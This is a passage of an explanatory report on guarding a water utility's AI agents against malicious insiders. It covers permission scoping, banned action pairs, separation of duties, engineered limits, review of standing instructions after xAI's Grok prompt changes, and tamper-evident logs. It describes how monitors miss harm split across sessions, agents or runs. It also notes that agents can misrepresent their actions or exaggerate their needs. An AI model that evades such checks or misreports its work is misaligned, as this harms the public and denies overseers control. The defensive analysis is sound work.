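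The proof limits the agents far more tightly than it limits the supervising operator. A malicious operator starts with a scope of 300 stations and can set a task that covers all of them. Narrowing limits an insider only if someone else sets the starting scope, as a colleague does when approving the goal and its 14 named stations.

Permissions can also widen by accident. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a company's AI platform that was meant to confine each user to one workspace. When that restriction failed, without any attack, the software quietly gave the user their general access instead of refusing the request. An insider who discovered such a fault could trigger it on purpose and call it a glitch, so the software should always refuse a request when a permission is missing or broken.

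Limiting an agent's permission by number of actions works better than limiting it by time. Tallam summarises a proof by Parakhin that when a permission expires after a fixed time, the number of unauthorised actions an agent can take grows with its speed. The utility's agents can make 300 changes in four minutes, so a one-hour permission could cover 4,500. The repair needs only 28 changes, 14 to lower the pressure and 14 to restore it, so the permission could end after the 28th.

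### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

Suppose two mains supply the hospital, and the utility requires at least one to stay open. At 10 p.m. the supervising operator tells the agents to close the north main for a valve inspection. At 11 p.m. the operator tells them to close the south main for a leak test. Different agents handle the two requests, each request has a plausible purpose, and the agents are authorized to close either main. A check that evaluates each request separately approves both, and the hospital loses its water.

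*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this problem. One agent might hold "12" and another "34", while a third joins them into the access code 1234 and proposes to send it to someone unauthorized. The reviewing software let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions when it read each piece separately, and none when it read the pieces together. The system completed 459 of 480 permitted actions in both cases, so the improvement did not come from refusing more work.

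The researchers built those fragments to study the mechanism, so the result does not show how often such cases arise in practice. Reading everything together was also less reliable with many agents. When the researchers spread the pieces across as many agents as possible, the software failed to connect them in 19 of 168 cases, even though every piece was available. It let those actions proceed because it blocked only what it recognised.

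Muruaga's scheme uses the list of forbidden combinations. If "close north main" and "close south main" form a banned pair, the software records the first closure and blocks the second. Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence can produce a forbidden outcome if every such outcome requires at least one banned pair and the software checks actions one at a time. The proof is that the software blocks whichever action in a pair comes second, because the other is already in the history.

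The scheme depends heavily on a complete list. In a public set of 544 simulated data thefts, all succeeded without the scheme and none succeeded with the full list. Removing a single pair from the list let 39.9% succeed. Among 510 attacks that needed only one harmful action, 60.4% succeeded even with the full list, because there was no combination of actions to detect. In another set of tests, the scheme made agents complete their users' tasks 8.6 percentage points less often when a simulated person could approve blocked actions, and 13.9 points less often when nobody could.

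Two features of the software would help an insider at the utility. It keeps its history for one session only, so an attacker who split the work across two sessions got through, as Muruaga acknowledges. The operator could close the north main, log out, log in again and close the south one. The person who starts a session also declares its purpose, which can lift a ban on combining two actions if it explicitly covers both. That is reasonable for an honest user whose work needs both, but an insider would declare whatever purpose lifted the ban. A control engineer, not the supervising operator, should decide which bans can be lifted.

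An interlock would protect the hospital better than remembering instructions. The controller on the south valve can check whether the north valve is open and, if it isn't, prevent the south valve from closing. This works across sessions, shifts and agents because it depends on the state of the pipes, but it needs a position sensor whose readings the insider cannot falsify.

Some violations can be found only by comparing decisions. Suppose that in a drought the operator may choose each night which of two districts gets low water pressure, and the choice should depend only on tank levels. The operator gives the western district low pressure whenever a former employer's factory there has a large order. Because each night's choice is allowed, a reviewer has to compare nights with the same tank levels to find that the choice changed with the factory's orders.

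*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will catch none of these violations. Better models do not help, because each run complies on its own. Nine language models almost always approved the steps of a constructed violation when they saw them individually, but flagged it when they saw the two runs together. None of the six guard systems the paper surveys compares runs. Even comparing runs may give only statistical evidence, because an honest operator might sometimes choose a district at random.

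Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in their field. The problem is easier for a water company than for a general-purpose assistant, because the company's engineers can list many of the dangerous combinations from the pipe network, though probably not all, and build interlocks for the worst.

### Who should hold which duty

The utility could divide the main duties as follows.

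| Duty | Holder at the example utility | What the same person must never do |
|---|---|---|
| Write standing instructions for the working agents | The two engineers | Set limits, change the model or hold the logs |
| Publish those instructions | The other engineer, or the operations manager | Publish a text they wrote |
| Write standing instructions for agents that check others | A water-quality engineer outside the 12 | Instruct the agents under check |
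| Set the engineered limits | A control engineer outside the 12 | Instruct agents or hold the logs |
| Change the model | The supplier | Instruct live agents, accept the change or hold the logs |
| Accept a new version of the model | The IT manager | Change the model or instruct agents |
| Hold the logs | A security officer who reports outside operations | Any other duty here except stopping the agents |
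| Instruct the agents day to day | The eight shift operators | Write standing instructions, set limits, change the model or hold the logs |
| Stop the agents | Any of the 12, or the security officer | No restriction |

The most important duties to separate are those that would together let one person cause harm and either hide it or remove the safeguards that would have stopped it. Nobody who instructs the agents should therefore also set the agents' limits or keep their logs, and this separation should be permanent. Writing and publishing instructions can be separated case by case, as can requesting and approving them, so one person may hold both roles but not for the same instruction. For example, the operations manager may cover a shift and approve other people's instructions, but never their own.

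Under the division of duties in the table, three of the 12 people could no longer instruct the live agents. One is the supplier's support engineer, who can currently instruct the agents and works for the company that changes the model. The other two are the engineers, who can test their texts on a copy of the system that isn't connected to the pumps. The remaining nine people could still give the live agents one-off instructions.

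Software should enforce the separations wherever it can. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents rely on, has a mode in which no author can publish their own text, however senior they are. It enforces the rule where the document's status changes, not just in the user interface, so an author can't evade it by bypassing the interface. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, similarly restricts agents, which can grant authority to agents they create but never to themselves. The utility's agents should likewise have no way to edit their own permissions or limits.

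The utility also has to state whether each action needs approval from all the relevant people or from any one of them. *SARC* (2026) makes this distinction and warns against software that silently defaults to one. Any one person should be able to stop the agents, but raising a pressure limit should require both the control engineer and somebody from operations. The utility needs a second control engineer, or it could end up as dependent on one person as San Francisco was on Childs.

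A rural water district with three employees cannot fill every role in this table, but it can keep the most important separations by using outsiders. The firm that installed the control system could set the limits, and a neighbouring utility or the county could hold the logs. Two employees could then instruct the agents and publish each other's standing instructions. Many banks require staff in sensitive posts to take two consecutive weeks off each year, so that somebody else does the job and may notice anything wrong. A small district could do the same by bringing in a replacement operator.

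Outsiders also bring risk. Boden, for example, worked for the contractor at Maroochy. A district that cannot find anyone suitable should give its agents less to do. If the agents can recommend a pressure but not set it, most of the table becomes unnecessary.

### Limits outside the agents' control

Writing a limit into a model's standing instructions does not enforce it. Jing told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and they still permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations in the test. Jing then put fixed software between an agent and the computer. One part judged each proposed action, another carried out only approved ones, and a third audited the record. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time without these controls and 7.7% with them. Much of the final drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came from a sandbox, which restricts what a program can touch regardless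 of what anyone has approved. The full system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks.

Jing assumed that the attacker could not alter the controls, and left out agents that collude. An insider might be able to alter the controls and to collude. Whether an engineered limit holds therefore depends largely on who can change it.

A safety instrumented system is the strongest common type of fixed limit in industry. It has its own sensors, a simple controller, and a valve or switch that puts the process into a safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. At a pumping station, it might cut power to the pump when a separate gauge reads 8 bar. Engineers rate these systems by how often they fail when needed. A system at safety integrity level 2 should fail between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 of the times it is needed. The rating covers equipment faults and design errors but not sabotage.

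Anyone with the right software can usually reprogram the safety controller, so many models have a physical key switch to prevent this. In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant and tried to install their own code, later named Triton. Staff had left the key in the programming position. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which exposed the attack. At the utility, the control engineer should keep the key, and the switch should stay in the running position.

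With a setpoint limit, a station's controller might accept only pressure targets between 2 and 6 bar, so it would reject 25 bar whether the operator was careless or malicious. The controller should also limit how fast the pressure changes. When moving water stops suddenly, the pressure rises by roughly the water's density times the speed of the pressure wave times the change in flow speed. For water moving at 1 m/s in a stiff pipe, that is about 1,000 kg/m³ × 1,000 m/s × 1 m/s, or 10 bar. A pump that stops too abruptly can therefore burst a main even if the starting pressure and the new target are both within the limits.

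A similar limit can apply to the whole network. If a gateway between the agents and SCADA passed only five station changes a minute, changing all 300 stations would take an hour instead of four minutes. The 14-station repair would take only about three minutes. If people can edit these limits through SCADA, an agent with SCADA access might edit them too, so the control engineer should have to change them at the station or through a separate connection.

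Staged rollout limits how far a new instruction or model can spread before anyone sees its effects. The utility could try a new standing instruction on three stations for a day, then on 30, and then on all 300. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, after which it introduced staged releases for that kind of update. Staged rollout works well against mistakes, which tend to show up early. But an insider can write an instruction that does no harm until a certain date, so someone also has to read the text. Someone other than the instruction's author should choose the trial stations and decide when to continue.

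Since 2011, US brokers with market access have had to run automatic checks that stop orders above set credit or capital thresholds from reaching the market, and the broker itself must control those checks. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The account that collected the resulting positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that would stop the orders.

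A limit also depends on an accurate measurement. Kerviel's fictitious trades made his position look balanced, so limits on the net position did not restrain him. An insider who could adjust a pressure gauge to read low would defeat a pressure limit in the same way. This is a good reason for the safety system to have its own gauge.

### What happens when the agents fail or stop

CISA and its partners advise owners to make AI systems "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". Adding AI to a control network creates new ways for the network to fail, so owners should cover these failures in their existing safety procedures and incident plans, and include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. They should also set thresholds at which control returns to systems without AI, for example when the AI's performance falls too low. Contracts with suppliers should specify when the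 owner can switch AI features off.

The advice leaves each sector to define its own safe state. Stopping a pump may not be safe, since people need water. Holding the last command isn't safe either if a malicious operator gave it. When the agents stop, each station controller at the utility should instead return to a schedule that the control engineer stored in advance. The utility should practise this switch, partly because staff who rarely run the pumps without agents may have forgotten how.

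The guidance suggests that as owners gain experience, their software can move from fixed thresholds towards detecting anomalies. A detector that learns what is normal may find subtler faults, but this change needs care because an insider who lowered the pressure slightly each week might train the detector to accept the result. The utility can keep the fixed thresholds when it adds anomaly detection.

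An insider can also exploit a fallback. For example, someone who knows that a false reading of 8 bar will shut down a pump can stop it without sending it a command. The stored schedule and the safety system both protect equipment better than supply, so the hospital still needs a second source.

### Harm within the limits

An insider may be able to do serious damage while every station stays within its permitted range. Suppose a utility has 300 stations of equal size, each may cut its flow by up to 20%, and the tanks can cover a total shortfall of 5% for a day. One station at its limit reduces the total supply by less than 0.1%, but all 300 together reduce it by 20%, four times what the tanks can cover. The utility therefore also needs to limit the total reduction to 5%, which would allow at most 75 stations to make the full cut at once.

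Repeated pressure swings wear out pipes and pumps even when the pressure stays within the permitted range and changes at the permitted speed. A cap on pump starts per hour reduces this wear. Harm by omission is harder to prevent because most limits restrict commands. If the operator tells the agents to leave a tank unfilled before a hot day, there may be no command to block. A float switch that starts the pump when the tank runs low would refill it without an instruction.

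These limits would not prevent all harm. Kanchi's defences kept agents within their assignments but did not stop them from exaggerating their own needs, and the drought operator who punishes a former employer never goes outside the allowed pressure range. Tighter limits would not stop that operator and would hinder honest ones. For instance, isolating a contaminated reservoir may require pressures that would be dangerous on an ordinary night.

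The utility can handle such cases by giving each limit an inner and an outer value. Staff could cross the inner value with a second approval or, in a crisis, through the emergency override. The outer value would protect against burst mains and empty tanks, and only the control engineer could change it, with a colleague from operations present. If staff keep needing to cross the outer value, the control engineer has probably set it wrong.

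## Reviewing and logging high-authority instructions

Within the engineered limits, the example utility's agents still do whatever their instructions tell them. The utility can reduce the remaining risk by reviewing the most powerful instructions before they take effect and keeping a reliable record of all of them. A high-authority instruction is a standing or one-off instruction that agents treat as binding and that can affect many pieces of equipment, accounts or agents. Some of the best-known unauthorised changes to such an instruction happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and affected a chatbot.

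### Unauthorised changes at xAI

xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X, and its standing instruction affects every reply. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that in February 2025 an employee added a line telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, the employee thought the change would help and did not ask anyone for confirmation. Users found the line because xAI let them read the standing instruction, and the company removed it once they pointed it out. Babuschkin said the system was working as it should. Openness did help people find the line, but only after it had begun to affect Grok's answers.

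The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that for several hours that day, Grok responded to many users' unrelated questions by discussing "white genocide" in South Africa. Newsday (2025) reports that when the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show and asked whether it was true, Grok brought up the same topic. Chatbot answers normally vary, but these kept making nearly identical points, so she concluded that somebody had hard-coded them.

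xAI took nearly two days to explain publicly what had happened. Its statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, blamed an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and that circumvented the company's existing review of such changes. xAI did not name the person or explain how the change got past the review. VentureBeat concluded that it could have been a political stunt, a protest by a disgruntled employee or a failed experiment.

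xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's standing instructions on the software-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

The company did start publishing its instructions. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text, and found no such transparency for leading models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. But Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* found that the published history lacked a line xAI blamed for a third incident, in July 2025, and called the company's manual publishing process inadequate. As of September 2026, the company's GitHub page, under its newer name SpaceXAI, showed no update to the published instructions since 18 November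 2025, although Grok 4.6 was available by August (Tech Dev Notes, 2026). xAI may have changed no instructions in those ten months, but it more likely stopped publishing them there.

The July incident also casts doubt on the other two remedies. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI released a code update that brought old instructions back into use, and Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, although the company had noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July. Public sources don't show whether anyone reviewed the update. A review that covered only direct edits to the instructions would have missed the change, because the old text came back through other code.

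Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a different change. Shortly before the July posts, xAI had updated its public instructions to tell Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. If that change contributed to the posts, publishing the instructions did not prevent the harm either.

A water company could not rely on public scrutiny, because publishing its instructions would tell attackers which stations matter most. Millions of people could see Grok's replies, but a slightly low water tank may go unnoticed until a hot day. The company therefore needs people other than the author to read an important instruction before it takes effect.

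### A review in six steps

Suppose one of the example utility's two engineers proposes a new line for the agents' standing instruction: "Overnight, keep pressure as low as you safely can, to reduce leakage." Water companies have a good reason to lower pressure at night, when demand is low and leaks waste more water. But "safely" could mean safe for the pipes, the hospital or the fire hydrants, and "overnight" doesn't specify the hours. The engineer may have written carelessly, or may want the hospital to lose pressure and the agents to get the blame.

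The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The utility could classify instructions by reversibility and by reach, as a rough measure of impact. It could leave out likelihood, which is hard to estimate for an insider.

| Class | Which instructions | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | One-off, easy to reverse, no more than 30 stations outside their normal range in total | Automated screening and a colleague's approval of the goal |
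| Wide | One-off, easy to reverse, more than 30 stations or any station on the short list of critical ones | The same, plus a quick simulation |
| Full | Every change to a standing instruction, and anything hard to reverse | All six steps |

Fixed software should assign the class, because an insider would choose the lowest one. It should judge an instruction by the worst outcome its wording permits, not by its stated purpose. It must also judge reversibility by the instruction's effects. An engineer can delete the new line in seconds, but very low pressure can draw dirty groundwater into leaking pipes, and deleting the line won't clean them. The proposed line needs the full review both because it is a standing instruction and because its effects may be hard to reverse.

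**The reviewer should compare the new instruction with the version in force.** The existing line reads, "Between midnight and 5 a.m., lower pressure to reduce leakage, but never below 2.5 bar, and do not change the station that feeds the hospital." A reviewer who saw only the new line might approve it as a sensible aim. A reviewer who saw both could tell that the engineer had removed a minimum pressure and an exception for the hospital. Deletions deserve at least as much attention as additions, because they can't be seen in the new text alone.

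The comparison should cover everything that affects the agents' behaviour, including descriptions of their tools, the menus they choose from and the version of the model. The July incident at xAI is a good reason to compare the text the agents load as well as the file that staff edit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend cryptographic signatures on authorised instructions. At the utility, the author and the publisher would each sign the approved text with a secret key, and fixed software would load only text with both signatures. If somebody edited the file at 3:15 a.m., the new text would not load, so the agents would not follow it. The protection fails if one person holds both keys or can change the software that checks the signatures.

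The utility can test both versions in simulation by running them on a copy of the agent system connected to a model of the pipes, using demand recorded on past nights. The tests should include a large fire, a failed sensor and a burst main. The utility should repeat each test many times, because agents may respond differently to the same text. For example, the tests might show that pressure at the hospital falls below 2.5 bar on 37 of 200 simulated nights under the new wording, but never under the old wording.

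Even 200 nights without a failure would not prove that the old wording is safe. If the chance of failure on any night is p, the chance of no failures in 200 independent nights is (1 − p)^200. This equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.015, so the test cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of about five nights a year. Simulation would also miss a line that takes effect only on a date or in a situation that nobody tested. The agencies add that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

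Someone independent should approve the instruction after seeing the comparison and the simulation results. In this example, the operations manager sends the proposal back and asks for hours, a minimum pressure and the hospital exception. The manager does not have to decide whether the engineer meant harm. An honest engineer can easily add these details, and adding them removes the ambiguity a malicious engineer would need as an excuse. If the engineer tries repeatedly to remove the hospital exception, security staff should ask why.

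The revised line lowers the minimum pressure to 2.3 bar and keeps the exception. The utility then puts it through the staged rollout described earlier. Before each stage, the reviewer writes down the expected pressures and leakage, and what result would end the trial. Staff should be able to return quickly to the last approved version, a mechanism the agencies call rollback. The software should offer only versions that are still approved. Otherwise an insider could restore an old text with a known weakness, or staff could do so by accident, much as xAI did.

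High-authority instructions should expire. A one-off instruction can end with its task, and a standing one might need renewal after 90 days. This limits the damage from forgotten lines, including those written by people who have since left. If the standing instruction has 60 lines, renewing each one every 90 days means about 243 renewals a year, or roughly one every working day. Someone can review that many properly if the dates are spread out, but 60 renewals on one morning would probably get little attention.

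Expiry can also remove protection. If the hospital exception expired because its author was on holiday, the agents could lower the hospital's pressure. Lines that restrict the agents should therefore stay in force until somebody reviews them, while lines that give the agents more freedom should expire. The most important restrictions should be engineered limits anyway.

### What automated screening catches

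A screen is software that reads each instruction before the agents receive it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using filters and analyzing the meaning of instructions to find malicious ones. They also recommend having a second agent check new tasks against policy before they are carried out. Fixed rules can reliably detect a pressure outside the permitted range, a critical station's number or the removal of a line that contains "never". An AI model can detect less obvious wording, such as "tidy up the records" in an instruction that would delete them.

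The Grok incidents give a rough idea of what screening can achieve. Almost any screen for political bias would have flagged the February line, which named two people and told Grok to ignore criticism of them. The May instruction to give a set answer on a political topic would probably have stood out too, although xAI's statement did not quote the wording. The July lines would have been much harder to catch because they sound like ordinary advice for a chatbot. One told Grok to "Understand the tone, context and language of the post" and to reflect it in the reply, and another told it to be engaging. According to Engadget, xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same conversation.

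xAI identified the harmful lines through ablation, which means removing parts of a system and testing what changes. The utility could do the same in simulation before release. Testing a 40-line standing instruction with each line removed in turn takes 40 sets of runs, but testing every pair of lines takes 780. It would make sense to test only the pairs that include a new line.

A screen would also miss a line such as "Match each district's supply to what customers used yesterday," because it looks like an efficiency measure. Under that instruction, a district that had no water yesterday because of a burst main would get none today. A simulation that included a burst main would reveal the problem.

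The utility can use a very cautious screen for standing instructions but needs a more selective one for daily work, which involves far more instructions. If a screen wrongly flags 20% of legitimate texts and the engineers propose 100 changes to standing instructions a year, staff have to clear about 20 false alarms. The same screen would produce about 3,650 false alarms a year, or ten a day, among the 18,250 one-off instructions assumed earlier.

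An insider could also mislead a screening model by adding text such as "The security team has already approved this request." The model should have no authority to accept such claims, and fixed software should check for the actual signature. Checks after an instruction is released help with harm that no screening could have recognised. The agencies recommend comparing an agent's actual behaviour with its intended behaviour, so that the system can raise an alarm or pause the agent if it strays.

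### Tracing an action back to a person

After an incident, an investigator has to trace a change at a pumping station to the person responsible. Surapani and colleagues describe each tool use by an agent in terms of who passed authority to whom, the operation requested, its target and details, the scope of the permission, the time and session, and the evidence of where the request came from. They intended this as a common vocabulary for comparing systems, but the same items also make good log fields.

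| Field | Entry for the night-time repair |
|---|---|
| Chain of authority | Operator 7 → orchestrating agent → agent 12 |
| Operation | Change pressure target |
| Target | Station 88 |
| Details | 2.5 bar from 01:00 to 05:00 |
| Scope | 14 named stations, 28 changes, until 05:00 |
| Time and session | 22:41:07, session 5512 |
| Origin | The operator's exact words, the work order and the approver's name |

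The chain of authority is the field most likely to be missing from the SCADA record. The utility can fix this by numbering every instruction and attaching that number to each task and tool call that follows from it. The software that passes messages between agents should attach the number, since an agent might drop it or copy the wrong one. The investigator could then search for the number and find all 14 changes and the reason station 88 was among them.

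A log entry identifies an account, but not necessarily the person who used it. If an operator left a computer unlocked, a colleague could have typed the instruction. Recording which computer sent the instruction and who had entered the building helps narrow down who sent it, and requiring a physical security key for high-authority instructions narrows it further. None of these measures shows whether somebody was threatening the operator.

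Repeating an instruction may not reproduce what the agents did. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) attributes this to data, configurations and policies as well as the models. The log also has to identify the model version, its settings, the standing instruction in force and the readings the agent received. With these, an investigator can at least check whether the agent had a good reason to lower the pressure.

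Logs should also include refused and blocked requests, so that security staff can look for repeated attempts. The agents' written reasoning is worth keeping as a lead for investigators, but it doesn't prove why an agent acted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can misrepresent what they have done, and recommend using several independent monitors to check agents' reports against system logs.

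### How a hash chain exposes changes

An insider who can edit the log can remove their name from it. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable, usually with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same fingerprint.

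A hash chain links each log entry to all the earlier ones. If e_i is the entry at position i and H is the hash function, the chain value is

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i),

where || means joining the two pieces end to end. The software takes the previous chain value, adds the new entry and calculates the fingerprint of both together.

A simplified example with small numbers shows how this works. Each entry is a station number. Each new chain value is calculated by multiplying the previous value by 31, adding the entry and keeping the last three digits, starting from h_0 = 7. Agents change stations 25, 88 and 50, in that order, and an insider later alters the second entry from 88 to 14.

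| Entry | Original station | Original chain value | Altered station | Chain value after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 242 | 25 | 242 |
| 2 | 88 | 590 | 14 | 516 |
| 3 | 50 | 340 | 50 | 046 |

For example, the original second value is 242 × 31 + 88 = 7,590, which the rule shortens to 590. If the insider changes only the station number and leaves the old chain values in place, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 516 instead of 590 and discovers the change. This toy rule is far too weak for real use, because anyone could easily find other entries that end in 340.

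Even with SHA-256, an insider who controls the whole log can recalculate every later value. The altered log would then end in 046 and pass every internal check. To detect the change, the auditor needs a copy of the original final value, 340, that the insider could not reach. The utility should send the latest chain value to its security officer, and preferably also to someone outside the company, such as a neighbouring utility. A SHA-256 value is only 32 bytes, so frequent copies need almost no storage.

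An insider can rewrite log entries until the chain value that covers them has been copied off site. If copies go out once an hour, someone could change all 300 stations in four minutes and have most of an hour to alter the record. Sending a copy every minute, and before each high-authority instruction takes effect, leaves much less time. The outside copy should also include the number of entries, so that the auditor can tell if somebody has cut off the end of the log. With only the chain value, an auditor can prove that the log changed but cannot recover the original, so the utility also needs a full copy of the log elsewhere.

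A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. If an insider switches off logging, changes a valve by hand and switches logging back on, the chain will still be intact. Writing an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, would reveal the gap, but to find the valve change, the investigator would need an independent record, such as flow meters, electricity use at the pumps or the door log. A hash chain also cannot reveal that an entry was false when it was first written. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, so separate software has to record what they do.

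### The audit gap at utilities

Many utilities appear to be far from this standard. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who said in October 2026 that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. This is one person's judgment, not a survey result, but it is plausible because conventional control systems were not built to record what an AI model read. Wilden also reports that wider use of AI is limited because utilities cannot audit its outputs.

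Better evidence may come from New York, where regulators are auditing utilities' use of AI. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* that the regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure in the growing use of AI to manage utilities. Auditors could ask each company to choose one action by an AI system and trace it back to a person. That would be a better test than asking whether the company keeps logs, since almost every company keeps some.

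### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the supplier, to keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 places a similar duty on the organisation that uses the system, such as a water company.

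These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in critical infrastructure. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is 2 August 2028. Ben, who blogs for Grepture, a software vendor with an interest in the argument, correctly points out that a company can easily set up six months of storage in December 2027 but cannot recreate records it never kept.

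The duties will cover the example utility if its agents count as a "safety component" in the supply of water. The 2026 regulation excludes AI that companies use solely for the non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or similar matters, but it includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples based on draft guidelines, counts an AI pressure sensor in a water system as high-risk. It does not count an AI tool that warns a grid control centre of a likely outage, because staff decide what to do and the tool is not essential for safe operation. The utility's agents set pressures themselves, so they probably qualify, while an advisory system like California's might not.

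Older systems also have an exemption. If a privately owned utility put its agents into service in November 2027, the Act's high-risk rules would apply only if the agents' design changed significantly after the start date. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply. An owner can change what agents do by rewriting their standing instruction, so whether the exemption still applies may depend on whether regulators treat a new standing instruction as a change in design.

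The Act also requires less than an insider investigation needs. Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification systems, and it does not require a hash chain or an outside copy. Six months of logs would have been enough for Post Rock but not for Société Générale, where Jérôme Kerviel's unauthorised trades went back more than two years.

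In the United States, NERC's standard CIP-007 requires companies to log successful logins, failed logins and detected malicious software on the more important grid control systems, and generally to keep these logs for 90 days. A log that met this rule could record that an operator logged in at 10 p.m. but not what the operator told the agents. The standard does not apply to water companies.

### Costs and objections

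Logs of instructions contain sensitive material. The example utility's log would reveal which stations feed the hospital and how staff respond to a burst main, and an operator might also mention a customer's illness or a colleague's mistake. The utility should encrypt the text and require two people to open it, except in an emergency. It can also store the text separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain, so that staff can delete the text after the retention period without breaking the chain. Someone could guess a short entry and check the guess against the fingerprint, so the software should add a long random number to each entry before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the text.

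Staff who know that everything they say is recorded may stop asking the agents questions, including ones that would prevent a mistake. To reduce this effect, the utility could delete questions that lead to no action much sooner than it deletes instructions. It should also avoid punishing people for honest errors. In February 2025, an xAI co-founder publicly blamed the change to Grok's system prompt on a former OpenAI employee who had not absorbed xAI's culture, though he also said the employee had meant to help. Colleagues who read that might well hesitate to admit their own mistakes.

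Another objection is that nobody will read the logs. At 1,200 physical changes a day, the utility would record 438,000 a year, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' logs are often repetitive and poorly structured. An unread log can help after an incident, but it won't prevent one. Someone independent should read every high-authority instruction and a random sample of the rest. A 5% sample has only a 5% chance of including a single harmful instruction, but if an insider gives 20, it has a 64% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95^20). Sampling is therefore useful mainly against people who act repeatedly, as Leeson and Boden did, and only if the reader recognises the harm.

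Storage is a smaller problem. If each entry takes up two kilobytes, a year's 438,000 entries need less than one gigabyte. The material the agents read takes up far more, but much of it repeats, so the software can store each text once and refer to it by its fingerprint.

The most serious drawback of review is delay. The six steps could easily take a week. That matters little for a change to night-time pressure, because the old version stays in force meanwhile, but it matters much more if the version in force is doing harm. One person should therefore be able to return to an approved version at once, with a review afterwards, as xAI did when users found the February line. If no approved version covers a new danger, the supervising operator can still use the emergency override, but the resulting instruction should expire within hours so that it cannot become permanent without a review.
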